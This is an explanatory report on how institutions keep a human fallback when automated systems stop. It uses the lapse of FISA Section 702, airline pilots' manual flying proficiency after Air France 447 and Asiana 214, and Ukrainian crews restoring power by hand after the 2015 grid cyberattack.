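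The length of the grace period also depends on when the court last approved a certification. In both 2024 and 2026, the court approved one a few weeks before Congress's deadline, so the agencies reached that deadline with most of a year left on the certification. If the certification had been due to expire in July 2026, the grace period would have ended about a month after the lapse, and Congress would probably have had much more reason to hurry.

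### Whether companies still have to comply

Before the lapse, several lawmakers warned that companies might stop handing over data. Himes said the theory that a certification was enough had never been tested in court. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that carriers would lose their protection from lawsuits.

The text of the law largely answers Crawford. The Congressional Research Service points out that it keeps the liability protection in place for existing directives. It also lets the court order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's briefing for communications providers, also concludes that a directive can outlast the statute.

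An earlier law provides a precedent. In 2008 the court ruled that a directive issued to Yahoo under the Protect America Act was still valid even though the Act had expired, and ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the decision without discussing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) argues that Congress has since strengthened the clause, and that companies have no incentive to resist because they face fines of at least $250,000 a day.

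Google's parent company could easily afford the fine. Elizabeth Goitein told NPR that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge, and 30 days at that rate comes to $7.5 million. Legal risk gives companies a better reason to comply, since refusing carries several risks and complying carries none.

A company could still cause delay. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), said providers might insist on a specific court order or deliberately delay their responses, and that Congress could have eliminated this risk by passing an extension. In 2024, two large providers reportedly told the government they would stop complying if the law lapsed. However, Reilly and Tiron (2026) report in *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* that five days after the 2026 lapse, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said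 companies were cooperating "so far". The legal argument for continued compliance is strong, and the companies appear to have accepted it.

### The Patriot Act powers that lapsed in 2020

Three other surveillance powers, usually known as the Patriot Act provisions, expired on March 15, 2020. One let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from the surveillance court. Another allowed wiretaps that follow a target from phone to phone. The third allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

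The transition clause here worked differently. It let the FBI keep using the powers in any investigation that had begun before the expiry date, and for any offence that had begun or occurred by then. The exception had no end date, so an inquiry into a long-established terrorist group could rely on it for years. Agents opening an entirely new case could not use the exception, and for them the business records power reverted to its pre-2001 form, which covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms.

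Congress came close to reviving the powers. *Wyden Statement on FISA Debate Agreement* describes how Senate leaders traded a short extension for votes on amendments, including one by Wyden to stop warrantless collection of web browsing records. His amendment fell one vote short. The Senate then passed an amended renewal 80 to 16 in May 2020, but the House abandoned its vote after Trump threatened a veto. Congress never passed a replacement, and its 2024 renewal of Section 702 did not restore the powers.

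Expiry dates can therefore end a surveillance power. This one could lapse without a crisis largely because the FBI had other ways to do the work: grand jury subpoenas, search warrants, ordinary wiretap orders and national security letters, which can demand certain records without a judge's approval. The FBI could also keep using the old powers in old investigations, so the change came gradually. Section 702 is much harder to replace.

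### What happens in March 2027

When the current certification expires, the government will generally have to return to individual court orders. Each application must identify or describe the target and give sworn reasons for believing that the target is a foreign power or its agent. At 100 applications every working day, the court would need about fourteen years to get through the 2025 list of targets. Many of those targets would not qualify, because Section 702 requires only that a target be a foreigner abroad whose communications may contain foreign intelligence. The Attorney General can authorize some surveillance without a court order, mainly of channels that only foreign powers use.

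The agencies would have to choose their most important targets and find other ways to watch the rest. On June 6, 2026, six days before the law expired, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for a plan to do this. They urged the government to list the targets it might lose, identify other methods of collection and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. The request was sensible, but six days is very little time to replace a program of this size. The transition clause has given the agencies nine months, but it also gives them an incentive to spend them lobbying for renewal, since a convincing fallback would weaken their case.

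In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. In 2023 Congress used that year's defense bill to extend the law for four months. As of November 18, negotiators from the two chambers had not decided whether to include it.

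Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants to renew the law before then because he says "a very different 702" would emerge from the next Congress. Warner also wants a renewal this year (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), while Wyden opposes one without major reforms. More than 25 civil society groups have objected to using the defense bill to renew the law, where members would have little chance to debate surveillance or vote on it separately.

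If the renewal goes into the defense bill, Congress will have restored an expired law with less scrutiny than an ordinary renewal would get. Otherwise, Congress will have until March 17 to renew it before collection under Section 702 stops, a deadline that was supposed to fall in June.

### Did the deadlines bring out information?

People often defend expiry dates by arguing that they lead to disclosures and bargains that would not otherwise happen. The best test of this claim is a deal Wyden made in April.

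The surveillance court's classified ruling of March 17 had approved another year of collection but also found major compliance problems. Wyden proposed that the 45-day extension require the government to publish the ruling before Congress voted on a longer renewal. He told the Senate that the law already required declassification, so the only question was when (speech reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026). He dropped the binding requirement after the leaders of the Intelligence Committee agreed to write to the administration, asking it to release the ruling within 15 days.

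The administration ignored the request. On June 3, with a Senate vote expected within days, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the ruling described serious abuses and was still secret. It remained unpublished in early December, almost nine months after the court issued it. The previous year's ruling was published after about six months, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). The deadline had led the committee's leaders to write a letter they might never have written otherwise, but it had not got the ruling published. Wyden, who already knew what the ruling said, had also agreed to the extension without waiting for the administration to publish it. Writing the release into the extension, as Wyden first proposed, would at least have legally required the administration to publish the ruling by a set date.

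The evidence on bargaining is better. Senators got votes on amendments in 2020, and the House agreed to new limits on FBI searches in 2024. In 2026, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent intelligence chief within hours of the failed House vote, though Pulte still took over temporarily. A legislature has good reason to care about who will exercise a power it is renewing. But anyone whose consent the bill needs has the same leverage. Less than a week after the lapse, Trump refused to approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated elections bill.

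### What the reviewers could know

Congress has to judge the program mostly on information from the people who run it. During the renewal debate that ended in January 2018, the FBI said it could not count its searches for Americans' communications. Congress accepted this and renewed the law for six years. A court opinion released in 2019 showed that the FBI could count them, according to *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*.

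Something similar happened after the 2024 renewal. The FBI had a tool for finding particular people's communications in data agents had already retrieved, and it did not count using the tool as a search. Agents could therefore look for Americans' communications without the approvals Congress had just made compulsory, and without adding to the published totals. The Justice Department shut the tool down. The secret March 2026 ruling reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar one, and that the NSA and the CIA had their own. Because nobody audited these searches, the Brennan Center argues, the improvement in the FBI's reported compliance cannot be taken at face value. Searches probably did fall a great deal, but the published figures, which fell from 119,383 to 7,413, cover only the searches the FBI chose to log.

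The dependence is not complete. Justice Department reviewers and the court found problems that the FBI's own statistics did not show. The department also gave Congress the classified ruling, and Wyden left a classified summary where senators and their cleared staff could read it. Members who made the effort could learn a good deal, but they could not discuss it with voters, outside experts or most of their own staff, which made it hard to build support for a reform. Wyden has also said for years that the program rests partly on a secret interpretation of the law. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a speech in which he said that Congress has been debating the program "with insufficient information".

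People outside government can do little to check this power. Americans never learn that an agent has searched for their messages, so they can't challenge the search in court. Companies that receive directives can challenge them, but they see only the demands made of them, not how agencies later use the data.

Even the main argument for the program comes from its operators. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. That figure may well be accurate, but it does not show how much of the information the agencies could have obtained another way. An interruption in collection might have given Congress some evidence of this, but the lapse provided none because collection never stopped.

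## Airline pilots: the FAA's push for manual flying practice

Airline pilots may have to take over from an autopilot within seconds, whereas the intelligence agencies had nine months to look for another way to work when Section 702 expired. If an autopilot loses the data it needs, it disconnects and sounds an alarm, and a pilot immediately has to fly the aircraft by hand.

The alarm gives pilots a reason to take control, and they always have the authority to do so, but it is less certain that they still have the skill. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that airline pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the agency by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly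 by hand more often, both on ordinary flights and in simulators. Bainbridge had proposed much the same for operators of automated plants thirty years earlier.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the flight computers detected that the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which sets engine power. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and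 lose much of their lift.

The situation required very little flying. Even in the backup mode, the aircraft would more or less hold its altitude by itself, although a pilot had to make gentle corrections to keep the wings level in the turbulence. Pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed that covered how to set the nose angle and engine power. The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds.

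Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply while trying to correct a roll. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and left its safe flying range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

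Neither copilot's training had covered manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. The BEA concluded that training did not make up for the absence of manual flying at high altitude and limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills.

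Air France 447 is a doubtful example of deskilling, because the copilots had never learned the skill they needed. They were more like newcomers who join an organisation after a machine has taken over the work. Pilots who train on highly automated aircraft can hold every required licence and still have no experience of situations in which they must fly without the automation.

The cockpit also made the problem harder to diagnose. The crew got no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated their other readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do,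 the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up.

The BEA criticised the assumption behind the safety plan. Designers and regulators expected any crew that lost its airspeed readings to steady the aircraft, work out what was wrong and find the right procedure. Crews on earlier flights had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure, which was evidence that crews were an unreliable fallback. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities still considered the risk under control, because those flights had stayed close to their intended paths and nobody had been hurt.

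### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was approaching San Francisco in good visibility. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, describes the approach in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and were well above the normal path when they reached that point.

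To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode. The target altitude on the control panel was above the aircraft's current altitude, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the aircraft's speed, into HOLD mode, where it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

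From then on, one of them had to watch the speed and add power by hand. At 500 feet the speed happened to be correct, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing and climbed away (a go-around). They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer complete one. It struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

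The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, an investigator's presentation, describes Asiana's policy as maximum use of automation. Pilots usually left the autopilot on until they were 1,000 feet above the ground. Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* points out that by then the aircraft was already at its landing speed and set up to land, so pilots had little left to practise. Outside a simulator, the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a 777 without an electronic glideslope, a radio signal that marks the correct descent path. According to the presentation, this pilot was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills".

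In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to allow for more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the mismanaged descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and the late go-around. The contributing factors included inadequate explanations of the autothrottle in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, too little training in visual approaches, and fatigue. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas, counts a lack of manual proficiency among the contributing factors, but that goes further than the NTSB's list.

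Asiana 214 shows how a partial handover can be more dangerous than a complete one. The pilot knew the autopilot was off but wrongly believed the autothrottle was still controlling the speed. More practice flying by hand would probably have helped the pilot manage the descent, but knowing exactly which tasks the automation had stopped doing would have helped at least as much.

### Poor flying and lost skill

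A third accident often raised in the same discussions is the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. According to the Inspector General, the NTSB found that the crew's errors in monitoring the aircraft showed a need for specific training in monitoring. That finding does not establish that automation had eroded the crew's ability to fly.

*Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a 2019 paper, reports that errors in manual flying caused or contributed to 92 percent of accidents worldwide between 2009 and 2016 that involved flight path management, which means keeping an aircraft on a safe course at a safe speed. The United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago wrote the paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets global aviation standards.

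This figure is weaker evidence of skill loss than it appears. It covers only accidents in which something went wrong with the aircraft's path, so a high proportion of handling errors is unsurprising. The pilots who made those errors may also have been exhausted, startled or badly trained, rather than having lost the skill through disuse. Researchers can separate these explanations better by testing pilots in a simulator and comparing those who practise with those who don't.

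### Which skills fade

In 2014 a NASA-led team published a test of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. The pilots flew a simulator with different combinations of automation switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group's physical control of the aircraft was mostly intact. When they flew an arrival by hand without those aids, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments.

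They did much worse at the mental work. When they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

The team also gave the pilots false airspeed readings, much like those on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 let the aircraft approach a stall, and half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times. Nearly all eventually worked out what was wrong, but pilots may not have time to do so in a real emergency. Pilots who said they sometimes practised recognising puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

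During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. One explanation is that pilots lose their mental skills when they stop following what the automation does. The study can't confirm this because it tested 16 volunteers only once, so nobody knows how well they would have done earlier in their careers.

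Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) had a larger sample and better comparisons. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, using basic instruments and no flight director. They divided the pilots into four groups by rank and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. A short-haul pilot may land several times a day, while a long-haul pilot makes only a few flights a month and shares the landings with the rest of the crew.

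Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. An experienced long-haul captain could therefore be rustier than a much younger colleague on short routes. The main limitation is that airlines, not the researchers, decided who flew which routes. The two groups also flew different types of aircraft, so recent practice may not explain the whole difference.

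The two studies measured physical control differently, which could explain why they seem to disagree. The NASA team counted only large errors, such as a speed more than 10 knots off target, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed the approach path. Pilots can become measurably less precise long before their flying is unsafe.

An older test of 30 experienced US airline pilots produced worse results. On a five-point scale, where the FAA's standard was 4, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80 percent of the pilots had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The Inspector General cites this 2010 study as evidence that pilots may overestimate their skill, which is a good reason to test their skill as well as ask them about it.

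*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, an FAA-sponsored project that ran from 2022 to 2024, looked at pilots who had stopped flying altogether. It compared 24 pilots in three groups of eight: those with recent experience, those away for six to twelve months, and those away for twelve to twenty-four months. Each flew seven scenarios in a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 simulator. Knowledge of how the flight management computer, autopilot and autothrottle work and interact was the most prone to fade. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates also appeared more vulnerable than planning or communicating.

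These findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots. The researchers also found that time away did not explain all of the decline. The project tested the effects of not flying at all, rather than flying every week with the autopilot on. Still, its main result fits the Asiana accident well. Pilots need to remember how the automation behaves as well as how to fly without it.

Some evidence suggests that lost skill returns quickly. RASG-PA quotes a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes, which reported that after a break pilots could regain up to 75 percent of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice. A refresher would therefore take little time, but even five minutes would have been too long for the Air France crew, who lost control in less than a minute.

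### What regulators ask for

The FAA issued its first safety alert on manual flying, SAFO 13002, on January 4, 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. The alert, which was nonbinding, encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in training and on ordinary commercial flights. The FAA was responding largely to two expert groups that had warned about pilots' dependence on automation.

The binding rule came in November 2013, but airlines had until 2019 to comply. It requires pilots to train in a simulator on six kinds of manual flying:

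- preventing and recovering from an upset, such as an extreme nose or bank angle
- flying a departure and an arrival by hand
- flying slowly, just above the speed at which the stall warning activates
- controlling the aircraft without reliable airspeed readings
- recovering from a stall
- recovering from a bounced landing.

Three of these would have been directly relevant to the Air France crew. The rule is the strongest part of the American response because airlines must follow it. But it applies to training, so an airline can comply fully even if its pilots rarely fly by hand on ordinary flights.

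Most of the later advice is about those ordinary flights. In 2016 ACT ARC, an advisory committee of regulators and industry representatives, proposed in *Recommendation 16-9* that pilots practise manual flying beyond the first and last 1,000 feet of a flight. It also wanted each airline to formally assess the risks of practising with passengers on board.

The FAA based its second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017), on the committee's work. In it, the FAA asks airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit. It recommends that pilots occasionally fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight where practicable and allowed. The captain decides when this is appropriate, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA also advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month,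 unless they have scientific evidence for them. The ACT ARC committee knew of no evidence for any particular number.

This is a reasonable position on the science, but it makes the advice hard to enforce. Without a minimum, neither an airline nor an inspector can easily say that a pilot has practised too little. A provisional minimum would have been arbitrary at first, but regulators could have adjusted it as they collected results.

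The third FAA document, *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), is an advisory circular, which suggests ways to meet existing requirements and has no legal force of its own. It makes each pilot responsible for being fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It also warns that policies covering only the use of automation can shift responsibility for the aircraft's path from the pilots to the machine.

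The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious than the FAA. Its revised bulletin of June 23, 2025, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, encourages airlines to consider more manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the FAA's circular suggests the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise and to monitor whether practice makes their flying less precise. The bulletin is not mandatory, and EASA judged that the concern did not warrant a binding safety directive.

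European airlines' policies on manual flying vary widely. According to EASA, some require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. A pilot's opportunity to practice therefore depends heavily on the airline.

### What airlines did with the advice

The Inspector General published its audit three years after the first safety alert. The FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying in response to the alert, and it had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. No industry-wide data supported the estimate that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time.

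The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and one of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The wording resembled the FAA's advice, but the airline's managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

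Training had similar gaps. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programs specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. A test like that measures how well a pilot uses the automation, and may show little about how well the pilot would fly without it.

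The FAA agreed that it should develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice, and pointed to its 2013 training rule. The Inspector General replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's requirements were sufficient, and left the recommendation open.

While the FAA was encouraging pilots to practise manual flying, other aviation policies were reducing their opportunities to do so. The FAA itself had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that use automation to follow precise routes. These save fuel and fit more aircraft into busy airspace. At high altitude, where aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, airlines require pilots to use the autopilot.

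More recent figures suggest that pilots still get little practice. RASG-PA reports that at three large airlines, manual flight averaged less than five minutes per flight. At that rate, a short-haul pilot who flies 40 flights a month and takes the controls on half of them would get less than 100 minutes of manual flying a month. A long-haul pilot who takes the controls twice a month would get less than ten. Most of those minutes probably come just after takeoff and just before landing, so pilots get almost no practice in the situation that the Air France crew faced.

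The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, surveyed pilots in 2019. Thomas (2021) reports in *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* that 36 percent of the 5,650 respondents said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Restrictions can be sensible, so the other 64 percent did not necessarily work for airlines that prevented practice. RASG-PA reports that 70 percent of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline allowed manual flying within limits. Only 1 percent reported recent manual experience in high-altitude cruise.

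Training may not have filled that gap. In the same IATA survey, 92 percent of respondents wanted more emphasis on unexpected changes from automatic to manual flight. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group later found training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand flying.

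### Why pilots avoid practice

Airlines record data from each flight and use software to look for unusual events, such as a steep descent or a fast landing. This flight-data monitoring helps them find hazards before an accident happens. But it also means a pilot who flies a slightly untidy approach by hand may have to explain it, and could probably have avoided this by leaving the autopilot on.

IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020) found that the strict treatment of deviations at some airlines led pilots to avoid hand flying for fear of disciplinary action. The firm IDT later surveyed training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines, and its president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results at a 2025 training conference in collaboration with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that respondents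 also described a considerable fear of showing up in the monitoring data and said that many airlines discouraged or prohibited manual practice on ordinary flights.

About 30 percent of the respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines claimed to know, and said they trained pilots in manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. Advani questioned some of those answers, partly because the safety department, rather than the training department, often monitored pilots. The survey covers few airlines and relies on managers' accounts of their own organisations. IDT planned a completely anonymous survey for 2026, which may produce franker answers.

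According to one comment in the survey, less experienced pilots also practised manual flying less than experienced ones. This is understandable, since they have more reason to worry about making a visible mistake, but they need the practice more because they have the least skill to fall back on.

Airlines could use flight-data monitoring to help solve the problem it has created. The recordings show when the autopilot was on, so an airline could count each pilot's minutes of manual flying and offer simulator time to those with the fewest. IATA recommends using the data to find and correct weaknesses without punishing pilots. RASG-PA would go further and have airlines accept more variation from pilots who are practising, until their skills improve. Airlines would still need to respond to dangerous flying, but they could stop treating every small deviation as a failure.

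### The case for leaving the autopilot on

The strongest argument against more manual flying is that fatal accidents have become much rarer as cockpit automation has spread. RASG-PA, which wants more manual flying, calls it undeniable that new cockpit technology has reduced the fatal accident rate, and cites Airbus figures that compare successive generations of aircraft. Newer aircraft also have other safety improvements, so automation isn't the only cause. But an autopilot flies more precisely than most people, doesn't get tired, and leaves the pilots free to watch for other problems.

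Practice on passenger flights also leaves the pilot who is flying by hand with less attention for everything else and gives the other pilot more to monitor. In the NASA experiment, pilots missed speed targets on 4 of 48 occasions during arrivals with full automation, and on 11 of 48 when they flew by hand with the flight director on. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction a cautious airline would expect.

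An invented example shows how small the acceptable risk might be. Suppose that in every million flights, ten crews unexpectedly have to take over in difficult conditions, and that regular practice raises their chance of coping from 90 to 95 percent. Practice would then prevent one accident in every two million flights. Practising on every flight would do more harm than good if it caused more than one extra accident in the same number of flights. Nobody has measured the benefit or the risk well enough to say which is larger.

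The risk depends greatly on when pilots practise, so EASA and the FAA both list conditions to consider. Hand flying an arrival is much less risky on a clear, quiet morning, when pilots have an alert colleague and an autopilot they can re-engage, than at night in a storm after a twelve-hour flight. Airlines can permit practice in good conditions and discourage it otherwise.

Simulators pose no risk to passengers, and they are the obvious place to practise stalls and high-altitude failures. But pilots in a simulator usually know roughly what is coming, a weakness the BEA identified after Air France 447. A 2013 NASA study, summarised by the Inspector General, tested pilots on abnormal events in the predictable form common in airline training and then in less predictable forms. It found that the responses they had learned might not carry over well to real flights. Advani adds that simulators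 are forgiving and don't build the confidence that comes from handling a real aircraft in real traffic.

In a paper that Thomas describes, members of the Royal Aeronautical Society's Flight Operations Group object to judging the need for practice by the accident rate. They argue that some airline managers treat a low accident rate as proof of low risk and regard training beyond the legal minimum as an unnecessary expense. They have a point, because the crews who mishandled lost airspeed readings before Air France 447 also contributed to a good safety record. But more manual flying on passenger flights isn't necessarily the best remedy. Less predictable simulator training and clearer cockpit warnings would address more of what went wrong on that flight.

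### Whether the guidance reduced accidents

No study has shown that the FAA's or EASA's guidance on manual flying reduced accidents. Even if the guidance worked, fatal airline accidents are so rare that the improvement could take many years to appear in the figures. Airlines also introduced newer aircraft and the compulsory simulator training during the same period, so a fall in accidents would have several possible explanations.

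More fundamentally, the FAA did not measure how much pilots flew by hand before and after its first alert. If manual flying did not increase, the guidance could hardly have improved pilots' skills through practice, and no one could tell from the accident figures whether practice works.

Researchers could study the effect of manual flying practice without waiting for accidents. Airlines' policies already range from near-total automation to regular hand flying, and their recordings show how much each pilot flies by hand. Researchers could compare that time with scores in an unannounced simulator test that included a navigation task and a loss of airspeed readings. They could also check whether airlines that allow more practice have more unstable approaches on passenger flights. The results would give regulators evidence for or against setting a minimum amount of practice.

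## Ukraine's power grid and the US Navy's sextants: keeping an older method in reserve

An autopilot leaves the pilot's controls in place, but automation in other kinds of work can replace the equipment as well as the skill. People can then take the work back only if somebody has kept the old equipment and still knows how to use it. Ukrainian electricity companies had both the equipment and the skill when a cyberattack disabled their remote controls in December 2015, and they restored power within hours. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then spent years bringing the training back.

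### Restoring power by hand

On December 23, 2015, an attack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in western and central Ukraine. It left circuit breakers open at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). A breaker is a heavy switch that connects or disconnects a power line. Operators normally work breakers from a distant control room, but they no longer could because the attack had also damaged the remote controls.

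The companies sent crews to the substations by truck. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training institute whose staff studied the outage, the crews switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around Kyiv, lost 30 substations and 80,000 customers soon after 3:30 p.m. and had reconnected them all by 6:56 p.m. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore power.

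Restoring the automated controls took far longer. Two months after the attack, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an official US alert, described all three companies as still running under constrained operations. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the companies were still switching substations by hand then. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who helped investigate the attack, write that automation was lost for almost a year. They object that people often misread the six-hour recovery as a defensive success.

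The fallback therefore had to work for one evening and then for months, which can take many more people. Suppose a company has 50 substations and one person can look after each. It needs 50 people for an evening. To staff every substation around the clock, it needs about 210, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. The Ukrainian companies may not have staffed every site continuously, but any long spell of manual operation takes people away from repairs and other work.

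### Why the crews could still do it

The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, according to E&E News, an American energy news service. The companies had kept these controls when they added automation that let operators open and close breakers remotely at many sites.

Ukraine also had people who could use the old controls. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the recovery to crews who "knew where to go" and could find the open breakers. According to Lee and Conway, Ukrainian operators already knew how to run the grid manually because they did it when lightning struck or equipment failed. These ordinary faults kept them in practice, so nobody had to organise special drills.

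Customers were used to interruptions too. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that many Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for much of the decade after independence, and that hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept backup generators. The weather was also unusually mild for December, above 10°C in many places. In a hard frost, six hours without power would have been much more dangerous, and the same fallback might have been too slow.

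A wider outage would also have needed more crews. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's customers, but it calls the response impressive.

### Whether a more automated grid could do the same

SANS warned soon after the attack that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources drew the same conclusion in its report on the *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), noting that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did and that the attack could have been worse.

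Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that a company with staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one whose equipment is scattered across several states. Michael Assante of SANS raised another problem when he asked how a utility would restore its grid if it no longer trusted the devices in its own substations. A crew can close a breaker by hand, but may be working from false readings if the only gauge showing the state of the line is digital.

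A 2017 review by federal regulators and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American high-voltage grid, was more reassuring. It examined how a small group of volunteer utilities would restart after a blackout without their computerised control systems. The utilities expected to manage, though more slowly and with more people in the field. However, the review only assessed plans, and the volunteers were probably better prepared than average. It also covered the high-voltage grid, whereas the Ukrainian attack hit local distribution.

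Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman had already argued in 2015 for putting more people and nonprogrammable backup controls at the most vital points of the grid. They recalled a worker named Fred who used to sleep at a substation and would change a setting when someone phoned him. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called pursuing a manual mode at the expense of cyberdefenses "a step backward", and preferred better patching and more secure software. Utilities have to choose where to spend their money, but patching cannot fully replace a hand-operated backup, because patching makes a successful attack less likely while the backup limits the damage if one succeeds. Adding backups also doesn't require rebuilding the whole grid, since Assante and his colleagues proposed them only for the most important equipment.

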